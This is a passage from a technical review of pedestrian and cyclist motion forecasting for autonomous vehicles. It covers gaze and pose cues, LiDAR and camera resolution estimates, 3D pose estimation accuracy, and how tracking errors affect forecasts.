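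The gains are small. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 2 centimeters in 14 milliseconds. Gaze outperformed head direction by only 0.24 centimeters, and only one of three significance tests met the stricter threshold Li and colleagues set to allow for multiple comparisons.

More than half of the 8.47 percent improvement came from context, and adding gaze to context improved the forecast by 0.78 centimeters. Context included whether the shuttle would yield, which largely determined what people did. They crossed ahead of the first shuttle in 261 of 266 trials when it yielded, but in only 82 of 271 when it didn't. A self-driving vehicle could also use its own plans to forecast what a pedestrian will do, but its decision to yield normally depends on that forecast, so it can't always decide first.

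A small average gain can also include large gains in a few cases. An average gain of 0.95 centimeters could come from a tiny improvement in every case or from a 95-centimeter improvement in one case out of a hundred, which would matter much more for driving. Li and colleagues show examples in which the model with gaze and context anticipated a hesitation, and others, mostly sudden changes of path, in which it did worse than the baseline.

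The way they smoothed the data may have made gaze look less useful than it is. They applied a Gaussian filter to each path, which normally averages each position with later ones as well as earlier ones, so the last position given to the model may have contained a little information about the future. This could explain why the baseline was off by only 0.27 centimeters half a second ahead, and it could hide some of the early warning that gaze provides. The gain from gaze alone grew with the horizon, from 0.13 centimeters at 1 second to 0.95 at 2 seconds. It's unclear whether the gain would keep growing toward the 8-second horizon of Waymo's benchmark, since a glance at a shuttle may reveal little about where someone will be long after the shuttle has passed.

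### Why the eyes can reveal more than the head

When people look at something off to one side, their eyes usually move first, about 20 to 40 milliseconds before the head. A reflex then keeps the eyes on the target while the head catches up. The eyes can make most of a small shift in gaze without the head, but for a larger shift the head turns too, and then the body. Head direction can therefore understate how far someone has shifted their attention.

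This should matter most when the shuttle comes from behind, and the results for gaze partly fit that:

| Approach angle | Baseline FDE | Gain from head direction | Gain from gaze direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 27.23 cm | 0.84 cm | 1.46 cm |
| 90° | 21.30 cm | 0.51 cm | 0.58 cm |
| 135° | 23.89 cm | 0.81 cm | 0.91 cm |

At 45 degrees, some volunteers turned their heads all the way toward the shuttle, while others turned them partway and moved their eyes the rest of the way, so head direction alone did not always show where they were looking. At 135 degrees, the shuttle was already in view, so eyes and head pointed in nearly the same direction and gaze added little to head direction.

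The eyes' lead over the head probably explains little of the gain, because the experiment recorded one sample every 50 milliseconds, which is longer than the lead. A lasting gap between eye and head direction is a more plausible explanation. Both cues helped more at 135 degrees than at 90, even though people had to turn their heads further at 90 to see the shuttle. One possible reason is that volunteers bent their paths toward a perpendicular crossing at the two oblique angles, which gave the model more changes of direction to predict. They strayed from the straight line by an average of 25 centimeters at 45 degrees and 27 at 135, compared with 13 at 90.

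Li and colleagues expect gaze to help more on a real street, because a headset's narrow field of view makes people move their heads more and their eyes less. But real streets also have shop windows, phones and other people to look at. They cite earlier virtual-reality research in which gaze-based forecasts got worse in visually complex or distracting surroundings.

The labels for what people looked at did worse than the best encoding of gaze direction, and the three coarsest labels made forecasts slightly worse than the baseline. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a label discards the speed and direction of eye movements and misses things people monitor in their peripheral vision. Another reason may be that "looking at a shuttle" described both people who were still waiting and people about to step out, since volunteers waited 5.5 seconds on average before crossing and spent 4.4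 of them looking at a shuttle. The advantage of direction over labels is also modest. The most detailed label gave an error of 23.29 centimeters, compared with 23.28 for gaze direction relative to walking.

### What changes outside the headset

In 30 percent of the trials with a virtual shuttle that never yielded, the volunteer crossed ahead of it. People might be more cautious with a real shuttle, which could hurt them. It's hard to know whether the virtual setting makes gaze seem more or less useful. Volunteers who feel safe may check the traffic less carefully, but they may also stare at the shuttle because there is little else to look at on the virtual street. Most of the volunteers were also university students, and the shuttle was much slower than a car on a typical city street.

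A bigger limitation is that every volunteer had a goal on the other side and eventually crossed. The experiment could therefore test whether gaze helps predict when someone will cross and which path they will take, but not whether it helps predict if they will cross.

On-board video avoids these problems, although it can't track the eyes. Czech, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *On-Board Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Using Behavioral Features*, used recordings from 27 European cities in which annotators had marked the head and body direction of every pedestrian. Their model observed a person for 0.6 seconds and predicted where the person's bounding box would be in the image over the next 1.6 seconds. It also received the car's true future speed and turn rate. Compared with a version that used only boxes and the car's motion, these inputs reduced the squared pixel error:

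| Added input | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Head direction | 11% |
| Body direction | 11% |
| Pose, as a skeleton of 17 joints | 14% |
| Body direction and pose | 22% |
| Head direction, body direction and pose | 21% |

Squaring the errors makes these gains look larger. A 22 percent reduction in squared error is about a 12 percent reduction in distance error, and the 11 percent reduction from head direction becomes between 5 and 6 percent. That is still more than in virtual reality, perhaps because a short sequence of boxes in a video is a weaker starting point than two seconds of precise positions. Head direction added nothing once the model had body direction and pose, which suggests that it helped mainly by indicating which way the person was about to walk rather than what they were paying attention to.

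In two of the examples that Czech and colleagues show, people faced the road and then stepped into it, and only the model that used body direction and pose predicted that they would. In another, a pedestrian suddenly stopped while crossing. The models that relied on bounding boxes correctly predicted that the person would stand still, while the one that used posture predicted that they would keep walking.

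### How often people look, and what it predicts

Most pedestrians look before they cross. In *Agreeing to Cross*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) compiled the Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) dataset from about 240 hours of driving. It consists of 346 short clips, most of them from Kremenchuk, Ukraine. They report that about 10 percent of people crossed without looking, but their counts give 14 percent, or 37 of the 261 people whose approach and crossing were both visible.

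In more than half of the crossings where people did not look, the approaching car was over 10 seconds away or already stopping. Nobody crossed without looking when the car was less than 2 seconds away, but with only 261 crossings, the true share of such cases could be as high as about 1 percent.

Looking is a poor guide to whether someone will cross. JAAD also includes 92 people who seemed about to cross but didn't, and all of them looked. Of the 316 people who looked, 71 percent crossed, while all 37 who didn't look crossed, so people who looked were less likely to cross. But Rasouli and colleagues excluded another 56 people who neither looked nor crossed, because their intentions were unclear. If those 56 count as potential crossers, the relationship reverses, because only 40 percent of the people who didn't look crossed.

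Looking at a car also doesn't mean that a pedestrian will let it go first. Where there was no traffic signal, what people did after looking depended largely on the driver, and most who crossed did so after the driver slowed or stopped. Rasouli and colleagues recorded few clearer signals, only 13 hand gestures and 11 nods.

*Are They Going to Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) tried to predict whether 315 people in the JAAD dataset, all approaching the curb or standing at it, would cross. Neural networks extracted image features for whether each person was walking and whether they were looking at traffic, and a simple classifier made the prediction from these features. It was right 39 percent of the time, or 63 percent when it also received features of the street, such as its width and any crosswalk. Always predicting "will cross" would have been right 74 percent of the time, because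 234 of the 315 people crossed. Results this far below that baseline suggest a weakness in the method, so the experiment is not good evidence about how well looking predicts crossing.

Human observers are much better at spotting people who might cross than at predicting who will. For *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) collected clips of 1,842 pedestrians, showed each clip to 15 people and asked whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. The clips lasted about 3 seconds and normally ended 1.5 to 3 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. The observers missed only two of the people who crossed. But of the 1,410 pedestrians who they thought wanted to cross, only 512 crossed in front of the car. A vehicle that stopped for everyone who seemed to want to cross would stop almost three times for each person who crossed.

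Rasouli and colleagues also trained a model to estimate this intention from video and gave its estimates to a forecaster. The forecaster's squared error over 1.5 seconds fell by 4 percent, which is a drop of about 2 percent in distance error. PIE has labels for whether people are looking, but the paper doesn't report how often people looked before crossing or how well looking alone predicted crossing.

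Newer models predict crossing far more accurately. *GTransPDM* (2024) reached 92 percent accuracy on PIE and 87 percent on JAAD, predicting 1 to 2 seconds ahead. Part of that accuracy comes from the share of pedestrians who cross in each dataset. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), most of JAAD's labeled pedestrians cross or are about to, while 1,322 of PIE's, or 72 percent, do not cross, so a model that always predicted "not crossing" would be right for 72 percent of the pedestrians in PIE.

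Body cues seem to contribute little to predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) compared the inputs of several crossing predictors and found that the bounding box mattered most and pose least. *PIP-Net* (2024) found that pose helped only in the last few frames before someone crossed. That could still be valuable, because a car has the least time to react then.

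*PIP-Net* also describes a flaw in many of these tests. A model given the car's speed can learn to predict crossing from the driver's braking. A driver who slows down has often already noticed that someone is about to step out, so the model partly relies on the driver's judgment. A self-driving car has no driver to rely on, and its own braking gives it no new information because the braking is based on what the system has already worked out.

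Looking may be more informative when combined with other behavior. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) describes a predictor that takes such combinations as inputs, including looking while stepping forward, and hesitating while the vehicle slows. It gets its gaze and head cues from written descriptions of the scene, but a car would have to extract them from its sensors. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Lightweight Pedestrian Head-Orientation Recognition Network for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction* that heads often appear at low resolution in traffic images.

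### Cyclists' shoulder checks, arm signals and starts

There is less evidence on cyclists' body cues, and most of it concerns whether a computer can recognize them. *Intention Recognition of Pedestrians and Cyclists by 2D Pose Estimation* (2019) introduced a dataset of 219 arm signals in clips of about 10 seconds, covering left turns, two versions of the right-turn signal, and stops. Researchers can use such a dataset to test whether a model recognizes a signal, but forecasting also requires knowing how many turning cyclists signal. If a fifth of the cyclists at a junction turn left and half of those signal first, seeing no signal lowers the chance of a left turn only from 20 to 11 percent.

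A signal can also come too early. If a cyclist puts the signaling hand back on the handlebars 2 seconds before turning, a one-second history like that in Waymo's benchmark no longer includes the signal during the final second before the turn.

A cyclist's shoulder check should be easier to detect than a pedestrian's sideways glance, because cyclists have to turn their heads to see traffic behind them. Head direction may still understate how far back the cyclist is looking. In the experiment by Li, Feng and Krueger, which included no cyclists, some volunteers turned their heads only partway when the shuttle came from behind and moved their eyes the rest of the way. Like a look from the curb, a shoulder check is also ambiguous, since the cyclist may see a car and wait.

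Body movement could matter most when a cyclist is about to start, because a stationary bicycle has no recent motion to forecast from. A cyclist who accelerates from rest at 1 meter per second squared travels half a meter in one second and 2 meters in two. A foot moving onto a pedal or a shift of weight could provide some warning before the bounding box moves. *Early Start Intention Detection of Cyclists Using Motion History Images* (2018) treats this as a detection problem, using images that combine several moments of recent movement. Pedaling is harder to interpret once the bicycle is moving, because cyclists stop pedaling before turns, before stops and when they coast downhill.

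## How well pose and gaze can be measured from a moving vehicle

A car has to measure a turned head or a foot on a pedal from tens of meters away while driving, often in poor light, whereas a virtual-reality headset tracks the eyes from a few centimeters away. What the car can measure depends on how many laser points hit the person and how many camera pixels the person fills, and geometry gives a fair estimate of both.

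### Laser points on a pedestrian

The 2,650 columns of the roof LiDAR behind Waymo's public data cover a full circle, so they are 0.136 degrees apart. According to Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, the 64 rows run from 17.6 degrees below the horizontal to 2.4 degrees above it, which puts them about 0.31 degrees apart if the spacing is even. At distance $r$, a person of width $w$ and height $h$ gets about

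$$N = \frac{w\,h}{r^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\varphi}$$

points, where $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta\varphi$ are the column and row spacing in radians. For someone 0.5 meters wide and 1.7 meters tall, that comes to about 660 points at 10 meters, 73 at 30 meters and 18 at 60 meters.

These numbers are rough. The formula overcounts because a body doesn't fill the rectangle around it, and it undercounts for people far away if the real rows are denser near the horizon. Still, measured counts are reasonably close. *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (Galaaoui, Valle and colleagues, 2025), a review, reports that the people with pose labels in Waymo's data were on average 14.5 meters from the sensor and had 384 points each. The formula gives 313 at that distance. The average count should be higher than the formula's count at the average distance, because nearby people have so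 many more points than distant ones. Second echoes and stray ground points near the feet may add a few more.

At 30 meters, the 73 points form a grid of about 10 rows by 7 columns. A leg is two columns wide, so a wide stride leaves a visible gap. Someone standing side-on covers about four columns instead of seven, so width is a clue to which way the trunk faces, but the front and back of a body have much the same outline. About three points land on the head.

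Three laser points can't show which way a head is turned. At 10 meters, about 28 points land on the head, which may be enough to tell a profile from a full face, since a head is longer than it is wide. Even then, the points probably can't show finer detail such as the nose, which sticks out by about 2 centimeters. *HuLiGen* (Galaaoui, Samet and Picard, 2026) found that real laser points in Waymo's data lie a median of 3 centimeters from the surface of a body model fitted to the person. That is more than the nose sticks out, though some of the distance comes from clothing, hair and error in the fit.

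A LiDAR point cloud can recover some of the posture that a bounding box loses, but not the gaze. An iris is about 12 millimeters across, and the columns of LiDAR points are that close together only within 5 meters of the sensor, the rows only within about 2 meters. Turning the eye also barely changes its shape, and Waymo's motion dataset rounds distances to 5 millimeters.

LiDAR has an advantage with moving bodies. The sensor takes a tenth of a second to rotate once, but it passes over the seven columns of points on our pedestrian in about a quarter of a millisecond, so a swinging leg hardly smears.

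The counts above apply to the older LiDAR used to collect the public data. Waymo's current cars carry different sensors. Waymo (2026) describes its sixth-generation LiDAR as having greater range and better fidelity, so it presumably does better, but Waymo does not give its number of rows or columns.

### Pixels across a face

Cameras take far more samples of a person. The front camera images in Waymo's public data are 1,920 pixels wide and cover 50.4 degrees, which corresponds to a focal length of

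$$f = \frac{1920/2}{\tan 25.2^\circ} \approx 2040 \text{ pixels}$$

An object of width $w$ at distance $r$ is then $fw/r$ pixels wide in the image. The table is for the same person as before, with a face 16 centimeters wide.

| Distance | Laser points on the body | Camera pixels on the body | Face width | Iris width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 660 | 35,000 | 33 pixels | 2.4 pixels |
| 20 m | 160 | 8,800 | 16 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
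| 30 m | 73 | 3,900 | 11 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 60 m | 18 | 980 | 5 pixels | 0.4 pixels |

The camera gets more than 50 pixels for every laser point. At 30 meters, a face is 11 pixels wide in the image, which in daylight should be enough to tell whether the person is facing the car, looking along the street or facing away. It is not enough to tell where the eyes are pointed, because each eye is only about 2 pixels wide.

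To measure gaze, the software has to locate the iris within the eye. If the eyes turn by 20 degrees, the iris moves sideways by about 4 millimeters, which is 0.3 pixels at 30 meters. If a system needs a shift of at least 2 pixels to detect the movement reliably, it would work only within about 4 meters with these images.

Waymo's newer cameras have 17 megapixels, about seven times as many as the public images. With the same field of view, that would extend the range to 11 meters. The actual gain is probably smaller, because Waymo also cut the number of cameras by more than half, so each one presumably covers a wider angle. (The public images also understate the older cameras, since Sun and colleagues cropped and shrank them before release.)

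A car at 10 meters per second that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 10 meters to stop, so a measurement made even 11 meters away leaves it almost no time to respond. Gaze looks more practical for a slow shuttle like the one in the virtual street, which at 15 kilometers per hour could stop in under 2 meters. For an ordinary car in traffic, head direction is the realistic substitute, though it is less complete.

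### Darkness, glare, blur and obstruction

The pixel counts apply to a sharp, well-lit image. At night the camera depends on street lamps and headlights, while LiDAR supplies its own light. Waymo says its new cameras can pick out details in deep shadow even with high beams shining into them, but it gives no measurements. Public data is of limited use for checking how well pose estimation works in the dark, because only 102 of the 1,000 training and validation scenes that Sun and colleagues released are from nighttime.

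Motion blur comes mostly from the car's own movement. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second and its camera's exposure lasts 5 milliseconds, the whole image blurs by about 3.5 pixels, a third of the width of a face at 30 meters. A pedestrian walking across the road at that distance adds only half a pixel of blur.

Bad weather affects both sensors. Fog, rain, snow and dust scatter laser light, which thins out the point cloud and adds false points. Sun and colleagues found that weak, unusually long echoes are a good sign of false points, so software can filter out some of them.

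Neither sensor can measure what is behind a parked car. A person's body also hides parts of itself. From the side, the near leg hides the far one at some point in every stride, and a person facing away hides their face and anything in their hands.

### From sparse points to a skeleton

A pose estimator turns the points on a person into keypoints, the 3D positions of joints such as the shoulders, knees and ankles. In *Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), several of them from Waymo, explain why 3D keypoints suit a moving car better than 2D keypoints from a camera image. A 2D skeleton changes when the car moves, even if the person doesn't. If someone is standing 10 meters to the side of the car's path, the angle from which the car sees them changes by 45 degrees over the last 10 meters before it draws level.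 Software can rotate a 3D skeleton to correct for this, and the skeleton is already in the same coordinates as the person's track.

Few laser points lie near each joint, and none lie inside the body where the joints are, so the estimator has to fill the gaps using learned body proportions. The Pose Regression Network (PRN), which several recent papers build on, first computes features for every laser point on the person. It then predicts joint locations from each point, and an attention stage combines these predictions into a plausible skeleton. LPFormer instead detects people in the whole scene, then runs a transformer on each detected person to predict the position and visibility of every joint. It also learns to label each point with a body part, which makes it more robust when part of the body is out of view.

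A skeleton from such a network always looks complete, even when part of the body is hidden. If a car hides someone's legs, the network can still output two ankles, but their positions reflect how people usually stand. A forecaster trained on those positions as if they were measured would be learning from guesses. Visibility scores reduce this problem, and Li, Shi and colleagues feed them to their model along with the coordinates.

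The networks are hard to train because 3D joint labels are scarce. Waymo's public perception data contains 2.8 million pedestrian boxes but only about 10,000 people with labeled 3D joints. Marking joints in a sparse point cloud is slow and uncertain, but marking them in a photo is easy, so weak supervision uses the photo labels to train the 3D estimator.

One version of this, WS-HPE, makes approximate 3D labels. Let $u_j$ be the labeled position of joint $j$ in the image, $p_i$ the laser points on the person, and $\pi$ the function that projects a 3D point into the image. The label for joint $j$ is the laser point whose projection lands nearest to it:

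$$\tilde{x}_j = p_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert \pi(p_i) - u_j \rVert$$

Matching camera images to LiDAR points requires precise timing. In Waymo's data, the two sensors are almost always synchronized to within 7 milliseconds, in which a pedestrian walks about a centimeter. The joint labels still have built-in errors. They lie on the skin or clothing, not at the joint itself, so a hip label may be 10 centimeters too close to the sensor. At 30 meters, the gaps between laser points also mean that the nearest point can be up to 9 centimeters to the side of the joint.

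The HUM3DIL method works in the opposite direction. It predicts 3D joints, projects them into the image and penalizes their distance from the 2D labels. This avoids the surface problem, but the 2D labels can't correct errors in depth, because moving a joint along the camera's line of sight leaves its projection unchanged. Depth has to come from the laser points and the few 3D labels.

Adding 2D photo labels to the 3D labels used in training reduced HUM3DIL's mean joint error on Waymo's data from 8.62 to 6.72 centimeters.

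Synthetic data is another way to address the shortage. The usual method poses a digital human body from a recording and calculates where simulated laser beams would hit it. Galaaoui, Samet and Picard object that these bodies have no coats, hair or bags, and that the simulated points lack the noise of a real sensor. Their model, HuLiGen, is trained on real point clouds to generate the points a LiDAR would return for a given pose, body shape and distance. They used it to generate about 48,000 synthetic people, trained PRN on them, and then continued training on real data.

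Adding synthetic people reduced the error on Waymo's data from 6.74 centimeters to 5.85. Most of the gain seems to come from having more poses rather than more realistic points, since the best version with simulated beams reached 5.98. The benefit was much larger with little real data. When the whole procedure used only a tenth of the real examples, the error was 7.57 centimeters with the synthetic people and 13.27 without them.

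### How accurate the joints are

The standard measure is the mean distance between the estimated and labeled positions of $J$ joints:

$$\text{MPJPE} = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert \hat{x}_j - x_j \rVert$$

The table shows published errors on Waymo's data. DAPT, the best of these methods, was also trained on a separate collection of 184,000 LiDAR frames with measured poses.

| Method | Sensors | Mean joint error |
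|---|---|---|
| DAPT, with the extra real data | LiDAR | 5.16 cm |
| PRN, with HuLiGen's synthetic people | LiDAR | 5.85 cm |
| LPFormer | LiDAR | 6.16 cm |
| HUM3DIL | LiDAR and camera | 6.72 cm |
| PRN | LiDAR | 6.74 cm |
| WS-HPE | LiDAR and camera | 10.32 cm |

The ranking isn't strict, because HUM3DIL and WS-HPE used different test sets. The best results come from LiDAR alone, which is surprising because a person covers many more camera pixels than LiDAR points. This may be because the two methods that use cameras are older, from 2022. In the only like-for-like comparison here, adding the camera to WS-HPE reduced its error from 10.80 centimeters to 10.32.

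An error of 6 centimeters is small enough to show a foot that has moved 30 centimeters off the curb, but it would hide a small shift of weight. For the direction someone is facing, what matters is the distance between the joints that define it. Suppose the error at each joint is random, independent and equally large in all directions. A mean error of 5.85 centimeters then means a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 3.7 centimeters along each axis. The direction of a line between two joints a distance $d$ apart is uncertain by roughly

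$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{d}$$

radians. For shoulders 40 centimeters apart, that is about 7 degrees. For the nose and the center of the head, 10 centimeters apart, it is about 30 degrees. A skeleton from LiDAR should therefore give a usable trunk direction but a poor head direction.

Estimates for the head may be somewhat more accurate than this, because nearby joints are often off in the same direction and shared errors cancel out. Galaaoui and colleagues report that the error drops to 4.37 centimeters after each skeleton is shifted, rotated and scaled to best fit the labels, so some of the error is shared.

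All these errors are averages over people at very different distances, and the average distance is only about 14.5 meters. Someone at 30 meters returns about a quarter as many LiDAR points as someone at 14.5 meters, so the error there is probably larger, but the averages don't show by how much.

SLOPER4D, a dataset from a Chinese city, gives a rough idea of how extra LiDAR points affect pose error. It was recorded by following people on foot with a head-mounted LiDAR, at an average distance of 2.8 meters, and has 968 points per person. On SLOPER4D, PRN with HuLiGen's synthetic people has an error of 5.04 centimeters, only 14 percent lower than on Waymo's data. DAPT's error is 2.80 centimeters, just over half its error on Waymo's data. Extra points may therefore help much more when there is also plenty of real training data, although the two datasets also differ in their poses and labels.

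### Bicycles and riders

In a point cloud, a cyclist and a bicycle appear as one object, because the rider's feet are on the pedals and their hands are on the handlebars, leaving no gap to show where the person ends. Most of the points land on the rider, because a bicycle is mainly empty space. At 30 meters, the rows are 16 centimeters apart, so a sweep has less than a one-in-five chance of squarely hitting a handlebar 3 centimeters thick. Beams that clip a thin tube may also return an echo from whatever is behind it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the laser points on cyclists are noisy.

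Training data is also much scarcer for cyclists than for pedestrians. The public perception data includes about 620 individual cyclists with LiDAR boxes, compared with 23,000 pedestrians. Synthetic data doesn't fill this gap yet. HuLiGen generates only people who are walking, standing or running.

A skeleton of the rider alone would also leave out the handlebars, which determine where the bicycle goes next. In *Monocular Visual 8D Pose Estimation for Articulated Bicycles and Cyclists*, Corral-Soto, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that a bounding box follows the bicycle's frame, which can point in a different direction from the front wheel. Their method estimates eight quantities from a single camera image: three for position, three for the frame's rotation, and the angles of the handlebars and pedals. It locates 11 keypoints on the bicycle, such as the wheel centers, pedals and handlebar ends,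 and fits them to a 3D model with moving parts.

No photos with measured handlebar angles were available, so the researchers trained mainly on computer-generated bicycles pasted onto real street backgrounds. On similar images that the model had not trained on, with bicycles about 7 to 14 meters away, these were the average errors:

| Quantity | Average error |
|---|---|
| Heading of the frame | 6° |
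| Handlebar angle | 25° |
| Pedal angle | 31° |

The method estimates heading well, and more accurately than two general-purpose methods that also received depth data. Its estimate of the handlebar angle is too inaccurate to forecast a turn, because at normal speed even 10 degrees of steering produces a sharp turn. The handlebars in the test images were turned by up to 90 degrees either way, so always guessing "straight ahead" would have been off by about 45 degrees on average. The method's error is clearly smaller than that, but cyclists at normal speed rarely turn the handlebars more than a few degrees, so for them "straight ahead" would usually be the more accurate guess.

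Corral-Soto and colleagues' method is less accurate on real images, where they could check only the positions of keypoints, not the angles. In images 512 pixels wide, 43 percent of keypoints on Waymo's cyclists were within 30 pixels of the correct place, compared with 71 percent on generated cyclists. They attribute the drop partly to a shortage of labeled photos and partly to the quality of Waymo's cyclist images, which are usually blurred and low in contrast. Errors in estimated distance also shift the whole skeleton sideways or up and down in the image, even when the pose is right. The method takes a third of a second per image, which is too slow for sensors that record ten times a second.

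The rider's lean might be easier to measure than the handlebars. In a steady turn, a cyclist leans at an angle $\varphi$ given by

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{v\,\omega}{g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\omega$ the turn rate in radians per second and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 4.5 meters per second, a turn of 45 degrees per second requires a lean of 20 degrees, which puts a head 1.6 meters above the road more than half a meter to the side of the wheels. At 30 meters, that is a shift of about eight LiDAR columns. An upright bounding box can't record it, except by getting wider. A gentle turn with the handlebars at 3 degrees still moves the head by 17 centimeters, or about two columns. Lean may not give much warning, though, because by the time a cyclist is leaning fully, the track has begun to curve as well.

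LiDAR can also detect an outstretched arm, but not in every sweep. At 30 meters, a level arm 10 centimeters thick falls between two rows of points about 40 percent of the time. When a row does hit it, a 65-centimeter arm gets about nine points in a line, which stand out clearly from the body. At ten sweeps a second, a hand signal that lasts a second or two spans 10 to 20 sweeps. At least one should hit the arm, because the car and bicycle both bounce and the distance between them changes, which shifts where the rows land.

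## What LiDAR contributes before forecasting begins

A forecaster needs a person's position and speed before it can use their posture. On Waymo's public benchmark, LiDAR supplies both, even to forecasters that run "without LiDAR". To measure everything LiDAR contributes, researchers would also need a forecaster whose tracks came from cameras alone.

Ettinger and colleagues made the tracks accurate so that researchers could study road users' behavior rather than sensor errors. They write that most other forecasting datasets use tracks from the recording car's on-board system, which contain its errors, and that noisier boxes raise the lowest minADE a forecaster can reach. Because the labeling system uses later sweeps to refine each box, the last box before the forecast may reflect the person's next movement, information that a car on the road could not have.

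### How tracking errors become forecast errors

Take the woman walking at 1.25 meters per second, and suppose the forecaster simply extends her current motion. If the track has her position wrong by $\delta x$, her speed by $\delta v$ and her acceleration by $\delta a$, all along her direction of travel, the forecast at time $t$ is off by

$$e(t) = \delta x + \delta v\, t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta a\, t^2$$

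For a road user moving at speed $v$, a heading error of $\delta\theta$ radians moves the forecast sideways by about $v\,t\,\delta\theta$ after time $t$, so the same error matters more for faster road users.

| Error in the track | Forecast error after 3 s | After 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Position, 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Speed, 0.3 m/s | 0.9 m | 2.4 m |
| Heading, 10°, pedestrian at 1.25 m/s | 0.7 m | 1.7 m |
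| Heading, 10°, cyclist at 4.5 m/s | 2.4 m | 6.3 m |
| Acceleration, 0.1 m/s² | 0.5 m | 3.2 m |

The speed error of 0.3 meters per second produces an average position error of about 1.2 meters over the 8 seconds, more than twice Wayformer's average error for pedestrians. The forecast would still count as a match under Waymo's rules, which allow an error of 3 meters along the direction of travel for a slow pedestrian. The heading error would count as a miss because the sideways limit is 1.5 meters.

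Acceleration is especially risky to extrapolate. *SANDO* (2026), a motion planner for unfamiliar surroundings, estimates a person's acceleration while tracking them, because people stop and turn, but leaves it out of its forecasts.

Small position errors can produce large speed errors. If two positions a tenth of a second apart each have an independent error of 2 centimeters, the calculated speed has an error of about 0.28 meters per second. Fitting a line through 11 positions over a full second reduces the error to about 0.02 meters per second. But if a pedestrian started walking only half a second ago, the fitted line includes the time she was standing still and gives too low a speed. Precise positions are therefore most valuable just after someone changes how they are moving.

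Learned forecasters don't extend motion this naively, and training can make them more tolerant of bad tracks. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) retrained three vehicle forecasters on tracks with randomly missing positions. As more positions went missing, the miss rate rose by 30 to 40 percent for two of them and by only 3.6 percent for the third. However, the test always kept the most recent position, and it didn't add errors to the positions that remained.

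According to *RealTraj* (2024), most researchers train and test pedestrian forecasting models on the true past positions. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, warns that forecasts can get significantly worse when such models rely on a real perception system instead.

A tracker causes a different kind of error when it confuses two people. If they are standing a meter apart, one of them appears to have jumped sideways at 10 meters per second. In an example from *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), two pedestrians were walking parallel to a road at 1 meter per second. When the tracker attached one person's history to the other, the forecaster predicted that the second person would enter the vehicle's path.

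Trackers also lose people when the detector misses them for a few frames. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) compares several trackers on the same pedestrian detections. SimpleTrack kept reporting the right person in roughly the right place for a full second in 45 percent of the gaps, while most of the others did so in less than 1 percent. Some of the others were much better at recognizing the person afterwards. Fast-Poly almost never kept track of a person through a half-second gap, but it restored the old identity after 79 percent of these gaps.

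The trackers also took time to settle on new tracks, with only 39 to 56 percent stably established half a second after they began. A forecaster that relies on one second of clean history will often lack it for someone who has just stepped out from behind a van.

Tracks can still help forecasters despite these problems. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compares forecasters with and without tracking and concludes that careful tracking can improve forecasts considerably.

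### Extra training tracks from LiDAR in Delft

LiDAR can also improve forecasts by providing more training examples. In the View-of-Delft dataset, annotators labeled only the road users in a 60-degree view ahead of the car, although the roof LiDAR recorded in every direction. In *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*, Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) trained a LiDAR detector on the labeled part and ran it on the rest of each scan. A tracker then linked the detections into tracks.

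The automatic tracks provided more than twice as many pedestrian training examples as the manual tracks and nearly three times as many cyclist examples. But the automatic tracks covered only 66 percent more road users (587 instead of 353), so many of the additional examples show the same people at different moments.

The researchers first trained PGP, the best forecaster in the earlier Delft comparison, on these tracks and then on the manual ones. They gave each class its own network weights and version of the map. On these maps, vehicles could follow lanes only in the legal direction, while cyclists could follow them both ways. Pedestrians could move in eight directions, aligned with the nearest lane, or stand still.

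Together, these changes cut minADE over 3 seconds, the average displacement error of the best of ten predicted paths, by 22.2 percent for pedestrians, 20.0 percent for cyclists and 18.2 percent for vehicles traveling at up to 10 meters per second.

LiDAR accounts for only part of this. For pedestrians, the class-specific changes alone appear to have cut PGP's error by 14.8 percent, and adding the extra tracks then cut the remaining error by about 9 percent. For TNT, a second forecaster, the reported pedestrian improvement from the class-specific changes is 12.1 percent with or without the extra tracks, which suggests that the tracks added little once the model was class-specific.

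The extra tracks changed the model's training but not its inputs at test time, so even the 9 percent doesn't measure how much LiDAR helps during forecasting. Cameras covering all sides of the car might also have supplied useful training tracks.

None of the models predicted certain maneuvers. In one scene, a cyclist who had just turned into a one-way street pulled over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

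### Forecasting from sensor data

A detector gives each possible person a confidence score and discards those below a threshold, which can include someone half hidden between parked cars. Lowering the threshold would keep more real people but also more false detections.

Luo, Casas and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Oriented Pedestrian Motion and Scene Occupancy Forecasting*, avoided this choice by making two forecasts at once. Their network takes ten LiDAR sweeps and a map, detects pedestrians, and predicts a grid of probabilities for where each one will be. It also predicts the probability that any pedestrian at all will occupy each part of the scene. The starting point for this occupancy map combines the individual forecasts. If detected pedestrian $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being in a certain cell, the probability that at least one of them is there is

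$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

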